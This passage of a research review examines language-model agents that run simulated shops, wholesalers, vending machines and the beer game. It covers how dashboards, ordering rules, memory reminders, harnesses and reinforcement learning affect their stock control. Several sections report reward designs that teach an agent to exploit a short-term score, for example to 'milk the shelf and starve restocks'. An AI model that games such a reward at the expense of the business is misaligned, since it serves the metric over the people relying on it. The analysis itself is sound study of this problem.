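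A software task usually has a test that the finished program must pass. A program that fails today will fail the same way tomorrow, so the agent can go back and repair it. Nijkamp and colleagues' project also had a result that the agent could check. Running a shop has no such test. Shi and colleagues point out that costs build up and conditions change whether or not the agent acts, and that the score is whatever has accumulated by the end. An agent can process every sale and order correctly on a given day while the warehouse fills with goods that nobody buys.

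The difference may be one of degree, since METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But success at coding does not guarantee success in business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, which is worse than if it had spent nothing. Seventy-seven hours is too short to learn much about slowly changing stocks, but the losses do show how hard it is to make money when nobody has defined the task.

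### Separating incoherence from neglect

An agent that loses coherence should get worse at everything, so we can check for incoherence by looking at its performance on tasks that do not involve stocks. When o3-mini broke down in Vending-Bench, it spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. In AutoVend, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost the least profit through pricing and wasted the least stock, yet its machines were completely empty on 25% of site-days, even while it had suitable products in the warehouse. An incoherent agent would be unlikely to price so well. Sonnet may have been trying to save on visits, but the reference policy earned far more by keeping the machines fuller.

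In SMB Bench's matched quarters, the agent makes about as many decisions with a slow loss as without one, so fading coherence should have hurt Claude Opus 5.5 in both. It fell far behind the fixed buying rule only where customers reacted to short deliveries, though those reactions also made any mistake more expensive. The models' losses in CEO-Bench's shortened 50-day version also suggest that task length was not their main problem.

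The most direct test would be to have a new agent take over a business halfway through. Kimi K3's warehouse on day 169 would be a good place to try this, using a fresh copy of the model with no record of the earlier orders. If the copy looked up the 2,158 unsold units and still bought 80 more, it would be neglecting the stock, and the fault would lie in the model's policy. If it stopped buying them, the first agent's long history would be the more likely cause of the mistake.

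## Prompts, memory and tools that bring the stock into view

Kimi K3 could have looked up its 2,158 unsold units at any time, but its daily report left them out. A better report would be a form of scaffolding, which means the prompts, memory files, tools and rules placed around a model without changing its weights. People who cannot retrain a model can still change its scaffolding. What they should add depends on how the agent fails:

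| Failure | Scaffolding that could correct it |
|---|---|
| Losing track of the level | A ledger that adds up the flows every day |
| Missing a slow decline | Net flow and the time until the stock runs out |
| Misjudging delayed or accelerating effects | A simulator for trying out a decision |
| Ordering erratically, or far from its own forecast | A base-stock rule that sets the normal order |
| Forgetting an earlier order or diagnosis | A reminder just before the next decision |
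| Placing an occasional ruinous order | A hard limit |

Researchers have tested only some of these on language models that manage stocks, and seldom one at a time.

### Rewriting a sales dashboard

Suppose an agent runs a shop, and the only figure it receives for rice each evening is the number of bags sold that day. Over a week the figures are 38, 41, 40, 42, 43, 44 and 46, and business seems to be improving. Here is the same week with deliveries and stock added, starting from 420 bags on Monday morning.

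| Day | Sold | Delivered | Net flow | Stock at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 38 | 0 | −38 | 382 |
| Tuesday | 41 | 0 | −41 | 341 |
| Wednesday | 40 | 105 | +65 | 406 |
| Thursday | 42 | 0 | −42 | 364 |
| Friday | 43 | 0 | −43 | 321 |
| Saturday | 44 | 105 | +61 | 382 |
| Sunday | 46 | 0 | −46 | 336 |

Even the stock column could mislead a hurried reader, because Saturday closes at the same level as Monday. The decline shows clearly only over a full cycle of deliveries, so the new dashboard should summarise the week:

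- Net flow: 210 delivered − 294 sold = −84 bags
- Cover if deliveries stop: 336 / 294 = 1.1 weeks
- Time until empty if every week is like this one: 336 / 84 = 4 weeks
- Time for a new order to arrive: 3 weeks

The agent therefore has a week to order more. But if sales stay at Sunday's 46 a day, the shop's stock will fall by 112 bags a week and run out in three weeks, so the agent has to order that night.

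A few lines of code can produce this summary, so the model doesn't have to keep the running totals that Hou and colleagues found difficult for models. But the summary is only as accurate as its figures. If the shelf stood empty for half the week, the shop might record 147 sales instead of 294, and a new stock of 294 bags would appear to last two weeks instead of one.

Customer goodwill is harder to display because nobody can count it. A dashboard could show each restaurant's orders as a percentage of what it used to order, but a fall to 69% might reflect either short deliveries or a quiet month, and someone has to estimate how much each contributed. Comparing covered and exposed accounts, as one Gemini 4 Argon run did, is a sound way to do this.

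Dividing a stock by its net outflow also assumes that the outflow stays the same. At the start of year 10, the lake holds 401 tonnes of fish and is losing 14 tonnes a year, so a simple dashboard would show about 29 years until the fish run out, but they run out in only 12. For a stock that regrows, the software has to simulate each year in turn.

### When the total is already on display

Showing the agent a total may help little if the agent can already see it. In Deb and Krishnan's simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 saw the total every week but still treated 104 units stuck behind a blocked port as several weeks of cover. Its own estimate was roughly what a "weeks of cover" display would have shown.

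A list of expected arrivals by week would have been more useful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, build their ordering system around such a projection. Suppose that customers want 10 units a week and buy elsewhere when the shelf is empty. The shelf is empty now, 20 units will arrive in week 3, and an order placed today will arrive at the start of week 5:

| Week | Arriving | Sold | Sales lost | Left at end of week |
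|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A textbook base-stock calculation takes the 50 units that customers want over five weeks, subtracts the 20 on the way and orders 30. But the customers who leave in weeks 1 and 2 will not come back for their 20 units, so the shop needs to order only 10, for week 5. Liu and colleagues prove that the two shortfalls, here 30 and 10, always differ by exactly the lost sales. The projection also shows two weeks without stock, which the total of 20 units on the way does not show.

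The beer game study by Long and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that showing agents more stock figures will help. They added a coordinator that could see the whole supply chain and pass on selected information but placed no orders. Telling every player what the public had bought that week lowered costs for all four models, by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Sharing inventory positions or the amount of goods in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

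So information about a flow helped more than information about stocks. This makes sense in the beer game, where each player already knows its own stock and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The result suggests that a dashboard should show whatever information the agent lacks, whether about a stock or a flow. Joo and colleagues' proposal to print the inventory position in the prompt is still worth testing, but this result is a reason not to expect too much from it.

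More analysis did not always help either. When the coordinator sent five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone. The wording of the goal also mattered mainly for weaker models. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which names both of the stocks that cost money. Costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini but hardly changed for more advanced models. BioBlue's hint about balance also had only a partial effect on two small models.

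### Trying a decision before making it

A study of people gives better evidence on whether a simulator helps. Sawicka and Kopainsky (2008), in *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems*, added an interactive applet to the instructions for Moxnes's reindeer pasture. Eight students at ETH Zurich could choose a herd size and watch how the lichen responded on pastures that started in ideal, undergrazed and overgrazed condition. They then managed the usual overgrazed pasture for 15 years, three times.

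On the first attempt, four of the eight cut the herd sharply and then rebuilt it to the sustainable level, and all eight did so by the third attempt. From year 4 of the first attempt, their lichen was closer to the optimum than that of Moxnes's earlier participants, a difference significant at the 10% level.

Eight students is a very small sample, and most of them were studying agricultural economics and had learned about renewable resources. Sawicka and Kopainsky also compared them with people from earlier experiments instead of randomly assigning students to the two conditions. A larger follow-up, *Simulator‐supported descriptions of complex dynamic problems* (Kopainsky and Sawicka, 2011), found that the simulator improved both performance and understanding.

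Tabacaru, Kopainsky and colleagues (2009), in *How can we assess whether our simulation models improve the system understanding*, ask whether the applet teaches people how the pasture works or only gives them an extra practice round. People usually improve with repetition, and the eight students' first attempt was about as good as other people's second or third. The difference matters a great deal for a person who will manage a real pasture only once, but less for an agent that can run the simulator before every decision.

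Some agents already write their own simulators. On day 469 of its best run in CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that tracked when each group of customers would pay and projected the company's cash under several renewal rates. Nobody has measured how much such programs help. The models that write them are also the strongest in other ways, so comparing their results with those of other models doesn't isolate the programs' effect.

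### Advice, good and bad

A manager with a good adviser doesn't need to simulate anything, but the advice helps only if the manager believes it. In Moxnes's experiment, participants who received both good and misleading advice ended up with thicker lichen than those who received neither. After ten years, the lichen averaged 12 mm without advice, 19 mm when the good advice came with an argument about stocks and flows, and 25 mm when it came with an attack on the previous owner's greed, compared with an optimum of 30 mm.

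The argument about stocks and flows worked mainly for people who already knew something about them. Moxnes gave it to 36 students who had taken 9 to 15 hours of classes on the subject, and their lichen averaged 23 mm after ten years. Among 21 military personnel without that training, the lichen averaged 13 mm, hardly more than with no advice.

In a later experiment, *Challenges for sustainability* (2023), expert advice on its own countered people's tendency to wait and see. Most of the benefit disappeared when people also received misleading advice to wait.

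These results may not carry over to language models, which respond to advice differently. But they show why a good recommendation in the prompt might fail, because an agent's context can also contain an overly reassuring note from an earlier week or a long record of orders that seemed to work. A fair test of an advisory tool should include such competing advice.

### A rule for ordinary weeks

Software can place the normal order itself instead of advising the agent, leaving only exceptions to the model. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested several ways to divide the work on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 inventory problems lasting about a year each. The manager sees five weeks of past demand and then places weekly orders for a single product. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it served every customer immediately and had no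 stock left over, with losses counted as zero.

Their rule is a base-stock policy with a cap on each order. They tested the rule alone, the model alone, the rule using the model's estimates of demand and delivery times, and the model starting from the rule's order. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash and for Liu and colleagues' later system. The three middle columns cover only the problems with artificial demand.

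| Who sets the order | Immediate delivery | Four-week delay | Uncertain delay, some orders lost | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.818 | 0.536 | 0.107 | 0.445 |
| Model | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Rule, using the model's estimates | 0.860 | 0.558 | 0.243 | 0.501 |
| Model, starting from the rule's order | 0.839 | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| SabreAgent | 0.865 | 0.669 | 0.506 | 0.631 |

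With a steady four-week delay, the ordering rule did much better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues report that models can struggle to keep track of goods on the way and sometimes mistake random variation for a real change in demand. When nearly a third of the orders never arrived, the rule did very badly because it could not detect lost orders, which the model often could. Letting the model adjust the rule's order gave the best overall result of the four methods.

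Some agents write a sensible forecast and then ignore it, like the produce buyers who stocked less than 60% of what they expected to need. The most direct remedy is to feed the model's estimates into the ordering rule, which turns them into an order without another decision by the model. This raised Gemini's score from 0.434 to 0.558 with a four-week delay. But the model could no longer react to lost orders, and its score fell from 0.387 to 0.243 where those occurred.

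SabreAgent's results suggest that the problem was that particular rule. The system does not call a language model while it operates. Instead, it detects lost orders from the stock records, updates its estimate of how often they occur, and searches for the best settings. Liu and colleagues used a language model only beforehand, to estimate seasonal patterns from product descriptions and to help choose the form of the rule for uncertain deliveries. The system scored 0.618 without these contributions, which added only 0.014.

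Liu and colleagues also let the model adjust the finished system's orders within limits on 124 of the problems. This clearly helped in only one of the six groups, the one with real demand and lost orders. So a better default rule may leave fewer exceptions for a model to handle. The comparison with competing systems is weaker because Liu and colleagues had some information about the benchmark while they designed their system, and because the competitors used fairly weak models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

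People can handle exceptions too. In a classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues had 69 participants each play three of the problems. People who saw the model's proposed order and its reasoning before deciding scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model using the rule without human help. People who could give the model only general guidance, every four weeks, scored 0.464. Participants who approved each order could step in when the model overlooked a lost shipment, but those who gave guidance every four weeks might not have been able to respond before stock ran out.

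Leaving the arithmetic to software also prevents some absurd orders. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o had the information that a warehouse could hold 80 units, but advised the manager to wait until the stock fell to 89 and then bring it up to 80.

### Limits on the right quantity

A hard limit lets the agent choose freely within bounds. Long and colleagues gave each player in the beer game a fixed budget of twice the total customer demand. Costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, which already did well, they report a saving of 3% in one comparison and 22% in another. In the second comparison, the standard deviation between runs fell from 26% of the average cost to 12%, and the cost of the worst run fell by 45%.

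These are large effects for one line of code, but a budget prevents only extreme purchases. Customers buy 184 cases in the 25-week game, so a budget for twice that number lets each player order 368. The careless retailer in the earlier example, who ignored goods on the way, had ordered only 104 cases by the end of week 6, so the budget would not have stopped the stock from climbing to 52.

Suppose instead that the software reduces any order that would bring stock plus supply line above 44 cases, the level to which the careful retailer orders. The careless retailer still tries to order 20 cases in week 3 and 24 in week 4, but gets only 12 and 8. Its stock never rises above 12 cases, and its first 15 weeks cost 68 instead of 162, compared with 76 for the careful retailer. The limit works well because it counts the supply line, which the careless retailer forgets.

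A limit of 44 cases would work badly if demand changed. If sales rose to 12 cases a week, four weeks' worth of orders would come to 48 cases, so the limit would leave the retailer permanently owing customers four cases. Similarly, Long and colleagues point out that a budget does nothing if it is too loose and blocks necessary orders if it is too tight. Their budget was easy to set because they knew in advance what customers would buy.

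For the lake, the limit could be 20% of the current stock. That would allow 100 tonnes at the start and tighten automatically as the fish declined, provided that someone measured the stock.

### Reminders at the right moment

An agent may take a commitment into account at first and later stop doing so. *Remember When It Matters* describes a second model that monitors the first one as it works. After every step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates a file of facts, past attempts and their results, and then either inserts a short reminder before the next action or does nothing. In one customer service task, a traveller claimed to have Gold status with an airline, although the records showed otherwise. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on this claim. With the memory agent running, it received a reminder to rely on the records before it could act on the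 claim.

The reminders came from Claude Opus 4.6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks (seven more tasks) and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer service tasks. When Opus reminded another copy of itself, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

The study also compared different versions of the system on the customer service tasks, with Sonnet doing the work:

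| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No reminders | 55.0% |
| Whole memory file shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders without a memory file | 60.8% |
| Reminders when the memory agent judges them useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

Selecting what to show seems to work better than showing everything, although the 2.6-point difference is only about seven tasks. In the third row, an adviser that kept no file did almost as well, so much of the gain may have come from giving Sonnet a second opinion from a stronger model rather than from memory.

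None of these tasks involved managing a stock. A memory agent might well have helped Kimi K3 by telling it, just before its sixth identical order, that the warehouse already held thousands of unsold units. It would probably have helped GPT-6 Astra less, since that model kept ordering too little broccoli just after noting the shortage on its own.

### The same model in a different harness

A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. It supplies the standing instructions and tools, and controls what stays in the context. Chen and colleagues tried two open-source harnesses for CEO-Bench and found that neither managed the context reliably enough for 500 simulated days. They wrote a minimal one, which gives the agent a command line and ways to read and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the record of past actions from the context, keeping only the instructions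 and a memory file that the agent writes.

Chen and colleagues then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' commercial coding tools. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and finished with less cash than in the minimal harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' instructions are responsible, because they are written for software engineering. An agent set up to finish a job and hand it over may be less likely to keep checking on a company.

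This would fit the pattern in RetailBench, where agents neglected products they did not look at. But the harnesses may also handle context differently, so the fall in turns may not have caused the losses. Results also varied enormously between runs in the minimal harness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run there with $11.3 million in cash and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so a single poor run in Codex would be weak evidence about the harness.

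## Training agents on delayed consequences

Training, unlike scaffolding, adjusts a model's weights to make some actions more likely. In reinforcement learning, the adjustments depend on a reward, which is a score for how well the model's actions turned out. Choosing the right adjustments is fairly easy when the reward immediately follows the action. But a buyer who lets a restaurant down in week 2 loses orders for weeks, while making hundreds of other decisions that also affect profit. Identifying which decision caused the loss is the credit assignment problem, which Bansal and colleagues trace to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

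### Rewarding each day's takings

A tempting shortcut is to reward each day separately. Suppose a shop has 100 units in stock, sells 10 a day at $3 each, and can buy replacements at $2 for delivery overnight. One manager replaces what the shop sells, and the other never reorders:

| Day | Cash that day, reordering | Cash that day, not reordering | Total cash, reordering | Total cash, not reordering |
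|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| 10 | $10 | $30 | $100 | $300 |
| 11 | $10 | $0 | $110 | $300 |
| 30 | $10 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| 40 | $10 | $0 | $400 | $300 |

If the reward is each day's cash, training will teach the agent never to reorder. Even on day 11, with the shelf empty, ordering 10 units scores −$20 that day and ordering nothing scores zero. Total cash over 40 days gives the right ranking, but training then has only one number with which to evaluate 40 decisions.

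Discounting, the common practice of making later rewards count for less, can bring the problem back. In this shop, an agent whose rewards lose 4% of their weight with each day of delay would score higher by never reordering, however long the shop stayed open. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, warn that rewarding discounted cash flow gives an agent an incentive to "milk the shelf and starve restocks". Their simulated shop therefore offers a running score that includes unsold stock at its salvage value. This works for goods in a warehouse but not for customer goodwill, which has no salvage value.

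A short-term measure can also overfill a stock. Bansal and colleagues first trained a model on single decisions about how many onions to order, and scored each decision by its immediate margin. The scores rose while profit over 90 days fell. The measure encouraged large orders of one product and left out their effect on delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for everything else. In early prototypes, the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases a quarter for lack of room.

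### Copying the best buyers

Imitation avoids the reward problem by training a model to reproduce what a good buyer did. Bansal and colleagues took 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs by frontier models on four of SMB Bench's businesses and trained Qwen3.6-35B to predict them. Its predictions improved a lot, including on examples it had not trained on. But when it took over 24 archived quarters on day 60, 17 of its runs broke down before the end, and none of the 24 beat the original run.

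The breakdowns were technical. Eleven runs ended with a malformed tool call, four broke the tools' rules, and two exceeded the output limit. The seven that finished earned $1,284 more on average than the untrained model, but the standard error was $1,763, so the difference could easily be chance.

Bansal and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the transcripts and the model. The transcripts left out the frontier models' private reasoning but kept their pace, about 26 model calls a day for GPT-6 Astra. The failed runs made hundreds of calls. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the run, 63% of runs will fail within a thousand calls.

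Schmied and colleagues trained a small Gemma 2 model to imitate the choices of the standard algorithm for their button-pressing task. The model matched the algorithm's results whether or not the training examples included the algorithm's calculations, so imitation can work without examples of the reasoning. But each turn of the task required only one choice, which followed from a short formula. A produce buyer places many orders each morning, and they depend on much more.

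### Instructions that helped and instructions that hurt

Bansal and colleagues then switched to a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, which raised the average result from the same 24 mornings by $2,944. Adding advice from wholesalers and the formula for demand on days with empty shelves raised it by another $959 (standard error $332). The share of runs that beat the archived result rose from 8% to 38%.

Over full quarters on a fifth business, the same additions made results worse:

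| Instructions to the untrained model | Quarters completed | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 78% | −$8,599 |
| With the demand formula and wholesalers' advice | 58% | −$15,188 |
| With limits on calls per reply and on sums by hand | 100% | −$967 |
| With customer cover from day 0 and a cap on stock | 92% | $1,216 |
| The same, but cover optional if "clearly uneconomic" | 100% | −$4,473 |

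Each row except the last adds to the one above. Bansal and colleagues scored an unfinished quarter as a loss of $25,000, so the first two results depend heavily on how often the model failed to finish. Four of the five failures in the second row came from replies that grew too long.

The last row is more relevant to slow losses. Cover, the standing instruction to buy missing goods at the local market, usually loses money on the delivery it completes. When the prompt let the model drop cover that looked uneconomic, the model switched it on and off item by item, and short deliveries rose from 8 kg to 456 kg a quarter. In effect, the exception reintroduced the daily measure. Permanent cover, combined with the cap on stock, raised profit by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters but lowered it by $9,346 in normal ones.

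The model did not discover these rules for itself. The researchers worked them out from the records of the four training businesses.

### Four attempts from the same morning

Bansal and colleagues started reinforcement learning from archived runs. They picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 of a frontier model's quarter and replayed everything up to that point. Qwen3.8 then ran the rest of the quarter four times. The four continuations and the archived run all had the same history and the same later random events.

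A continuation received a reward R of 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions, was

advantage = (R − average R of the four) / (average R of the four + 0.000001)

The tiny number only prevents division by zero. One group started on day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter in which Gemini 4 Argon had lost $3,632:

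| Continuation | Ordered, days 60–62 | Delivered short | Emergency purchases | Quarter's profit | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 956 kg | 30 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 (cancelled cover) | 667 kg | 110 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 (ran out of cash) | 642 kg | 60 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5, so each winner gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. A lone winner would have received +3. In 8 of the 16 groups, all four won or all four lost, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from those groups.

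This method removes other explanations for the result, since the continuations differ only in what the model did after the chosen morning. It doesn't identify which order made the difference, because every action in a winning continuation gets the same credit, including the mistakes. Over enough groups, helpful habits should turn up more often in the winning continuations, but the training was short, with four updates of 16 continuations each.

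Rewarding profit in dollars worked worse. From the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, compared with 94% for the win-or-lose reward. Much of the credit went to continuations just for not breaking down, because a breakdown counted as a loss of about $65,000. When one continuation broke down, the other three looked much better by comparison and could earn an advantage of about +15 even while trailing the archived run by more than $3,000.

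### A business the model had not seen

Bansal and colleagues kept a sixth business aside for the final test. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8 ran it for 12 quarters each under the same instructions, which told both to cover every customer from the first morning:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with full cover on day 0 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Reversals of cover per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
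| Recognised the effect of empty shelves on sales | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Quarters with losses over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit, normal quarters | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| Average profit, customer-loss quarters | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Average profit, supplier-shock quarters | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
| Average profit, all quarters | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed how often the model recognised that empty shelves hide demand. It mainly made the model follow its instructions more consistently, as a remedy for the knowing-doing gap should.

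However, the untrained model's worst quarter accounts for part of this improvement. In that quarter, it misread a single onion order and switched off cover 31 times in two days, which led to 441 kg of short deliveries. If each of those 31 times counts as a reversal, they make up nearly half of the model's roughly 70 reversals over 12 quarters. The fall from three very bad quarters to one could also be luck.

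The average gain of $1,489 is only 1.3 times its standard error of $1,133, so the test doesn't establish that training raised profit. Results from the fifth business, which Bansal and colleagues used to choose between versions, don't establish this either. The trained model did $1,203 better there, but only because one untrained run broke down and scored −$25,000. Among completed quarters the untrained model did slightly better, and it was chosen under the selection rule they had set in advance.

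### Protecting customers by draining cash

The trained model lost money on the sixth business even in normal quarters, while GPT-6 Astra averaged a profit of $1,969 there under the benchmark's original instructions. Both models bought total supply equal to about 89% of demand, but the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on expensive emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190.

About 90% of that spending was on goods the model could have bought earlier from a wholesaler on credit. Bansal and colleagues think this was partly because the buyer was instructed to hold no more of a product than would sell before its shelf price dropped. For 12 of the 20 products, that price dropped after two days, although the products kept for 7 to 28 days and the restaurants paid a fixed price. The model held an average of 0.89 days' stock while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver, so it had little spare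 stock when a truck was late.

Emergency purchases also use cash, so the trained model protected one stock, its customers' loyalty, by running down another. Its available funds fell as low as $1,177, compared with $4,659 for Astra, and in 5 of its 12 quarters it could not pay for all the cover it had promised. In its worst quarter, it stopped cover on day 83 and lost $12,657.

Reinforcement learning did not create this problem, since the untrained model ran out of money for cover in 6 of its 12 quarters. The training didn't correct it either, perhaps because every practice session began on day 60 or later, so the model never practised building up stock and cash early in a quarter. Bansal and colleagues did not rerun the quarters with larger wholesale orders, so the cap is a plausible but unproven cause.

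### Charging each order with what follows it

In the beer game, a trainer can divide the blame more finely. Long and colleagues tried several rewards on Qwen-3 4B. One charged every order with the cost of the whole game, which blames an order in week 20 for a backlog in week 5. A better one charged each order only with costs from its own week to the last week, T:

reward in week t = −(cost in week t + cost in week t+1 + … + cost in week T)

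They then compared each reward with the rewards the same company received in the same week of other simulated games. An order gained credit if the costs after it were lower than usual for that company in that week.

Long and colleagues trained the model on random demand and tested it on the classic game, in which demand jumps once. Over 30 games, its average cost fell 40%, from 1,585 to 952, whereas with the budget limit and no training it fell 22%. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%, and the most expensive game cost 1,353 instead of 2,847. These results are much firmer evidence than the profit gain in SMB Bench. But Long and colleagues did not measure how much of the supply line the trained model takes into account, so it may have learned to account for goods on order or only to order more evenly.

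All four companies used copies of one model, which had learned from the experience of all four. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. However, their most successful shared model was trained by scoring each order only on the costs of the company that placed it. Pooling the four companies' experience may have mattered more than adding up their costs.

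### Better service, but little restocking

StoreBench is the clearest case of training that improved a score without improving stock control. The agent runs an online clothes shop with a limited number of actions in each half day. It earns up to 1 point, of which 0.7 depends on growth in the shop's net assets and the rest on service and attendance. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested seven frontier models on tasks of 30 to 45 days. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700, and a scripted shopkeeper averaged 0.764. The agent restocked too little or too late in 26% of the runs, and in 60 of the 693 it never ordered any goods. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash let the stock fall from 1,603 units to zero.

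Raghuvanshi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on five other tasks, each 7 to 15 days long. Its average score on the original tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that made a profit rose from 3% to 72%. It shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%, and handled 45% of returns, up from 16%. Some of the improvement came from working faster, since the untrained model usually hit its turn limit about halfway through.

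Yet the trained model placed fewer purchase orders than before, and neither version restocked much. The short training tasks may explain this. A shop can sell from its opening stock for a week or two, and goods ordered in that time may not arrive and sell before the task ends. Selling without restocking could therefore be a good policy in training even though it is a bad one over 45 days. Raghuvanshi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and suggest instead that learning to price and buy well takes longer training.

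The results by task are consistent with either view. The largest gains, about 0.45, came in a steady month and in one with little cash. The gain was only 0.09 when the season changed slowly, and the score fell by 0.03 when the agent had to rebuild the shop. These differences are only suggestive because they come from one trained model, run nine times per task. The trained model did worse on all 11 tasks than a script that followed a simple checklist.

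### Weaker habits and balanced rewards

Training can also weaken an agent's tendency to repeat actions. When an action had appeared up to ten extra times in the record, Schmied and colleagues' smallest model chose the most frequent action 70% of the time before reinforcement learning and 35% afterwards. The bias stayed strong when the record contained many more repetitions, as a long-running shop's record might. Training also made the model try more of the available buttons, and adding a bonus for trying new ones raised the share tried from 50% to 70%.

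In the button task, though, each reward arrives immediately and no press affects the next, so there is no stock and no delay. Schmied and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses experiment comes slightly closer, because the reward depends on how the game ends, but a game lasts only a few moves. Against a random opponent, the model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

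Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose using a concave reward, which gives less for each additional unit. They suspect that training usually adds the rewards for different goals linearly, so a model can do well by pursuing one goal and ignoring the rest. If the reward for each of two goals is the square root of the units it receives, putting all 10 units into one goal earns √10 ≈ 3.2, while splitting them equally earns √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5.

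A concave reward, which has diminishing returns, might have discouraged the produce buyer from protecting loyalty until the cash ran out, but this is untested. None of the training studies compares a concave reward with a linear one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose described rewards with diminishing returns in their prompts, and their models still often put everything into one goal. But they trained no models, and describing a reward in a prompt is different from training on it.

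### From one business to another

These studies all tested their models under new but similar conditions. Bansal and colleagues trained on four produce wholesalers and tested on a fifth with different suppliers. Long and colleagues changed the pattern of demand but kept the same game. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested on longer tasks with different events in the same shop. Consistent service and steadier ordering carried over to the new conditions. No study trained a model on one kind of stock and tested it on another, such as training on inventory and testing on fish stocks.

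Some skills did not carry over even between two produce wholesalers. On the fifth business, the trained buyer cut the failing supplier's share of its orders from 64% to 47%, because another supplier matched its one-day delivery. On the sixth, the reliable suppliers took two days to deliver. The buyer recorded in its notes that the failing supplier cancelled 15% to 20% of orders, but that supplier's share still rose from 67% to 75%. To use the slower suppliers, the buyer would have had to order earlier and hold more stock, which it had not learned to do.

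Different stocks may need opposite habits. A wholesaler benefits from keeping its customers' loyalty as high as possible, but an owner who kept Hey and colleagues' fishery full would earn almost nothing, because a full stock of fish does not grow.
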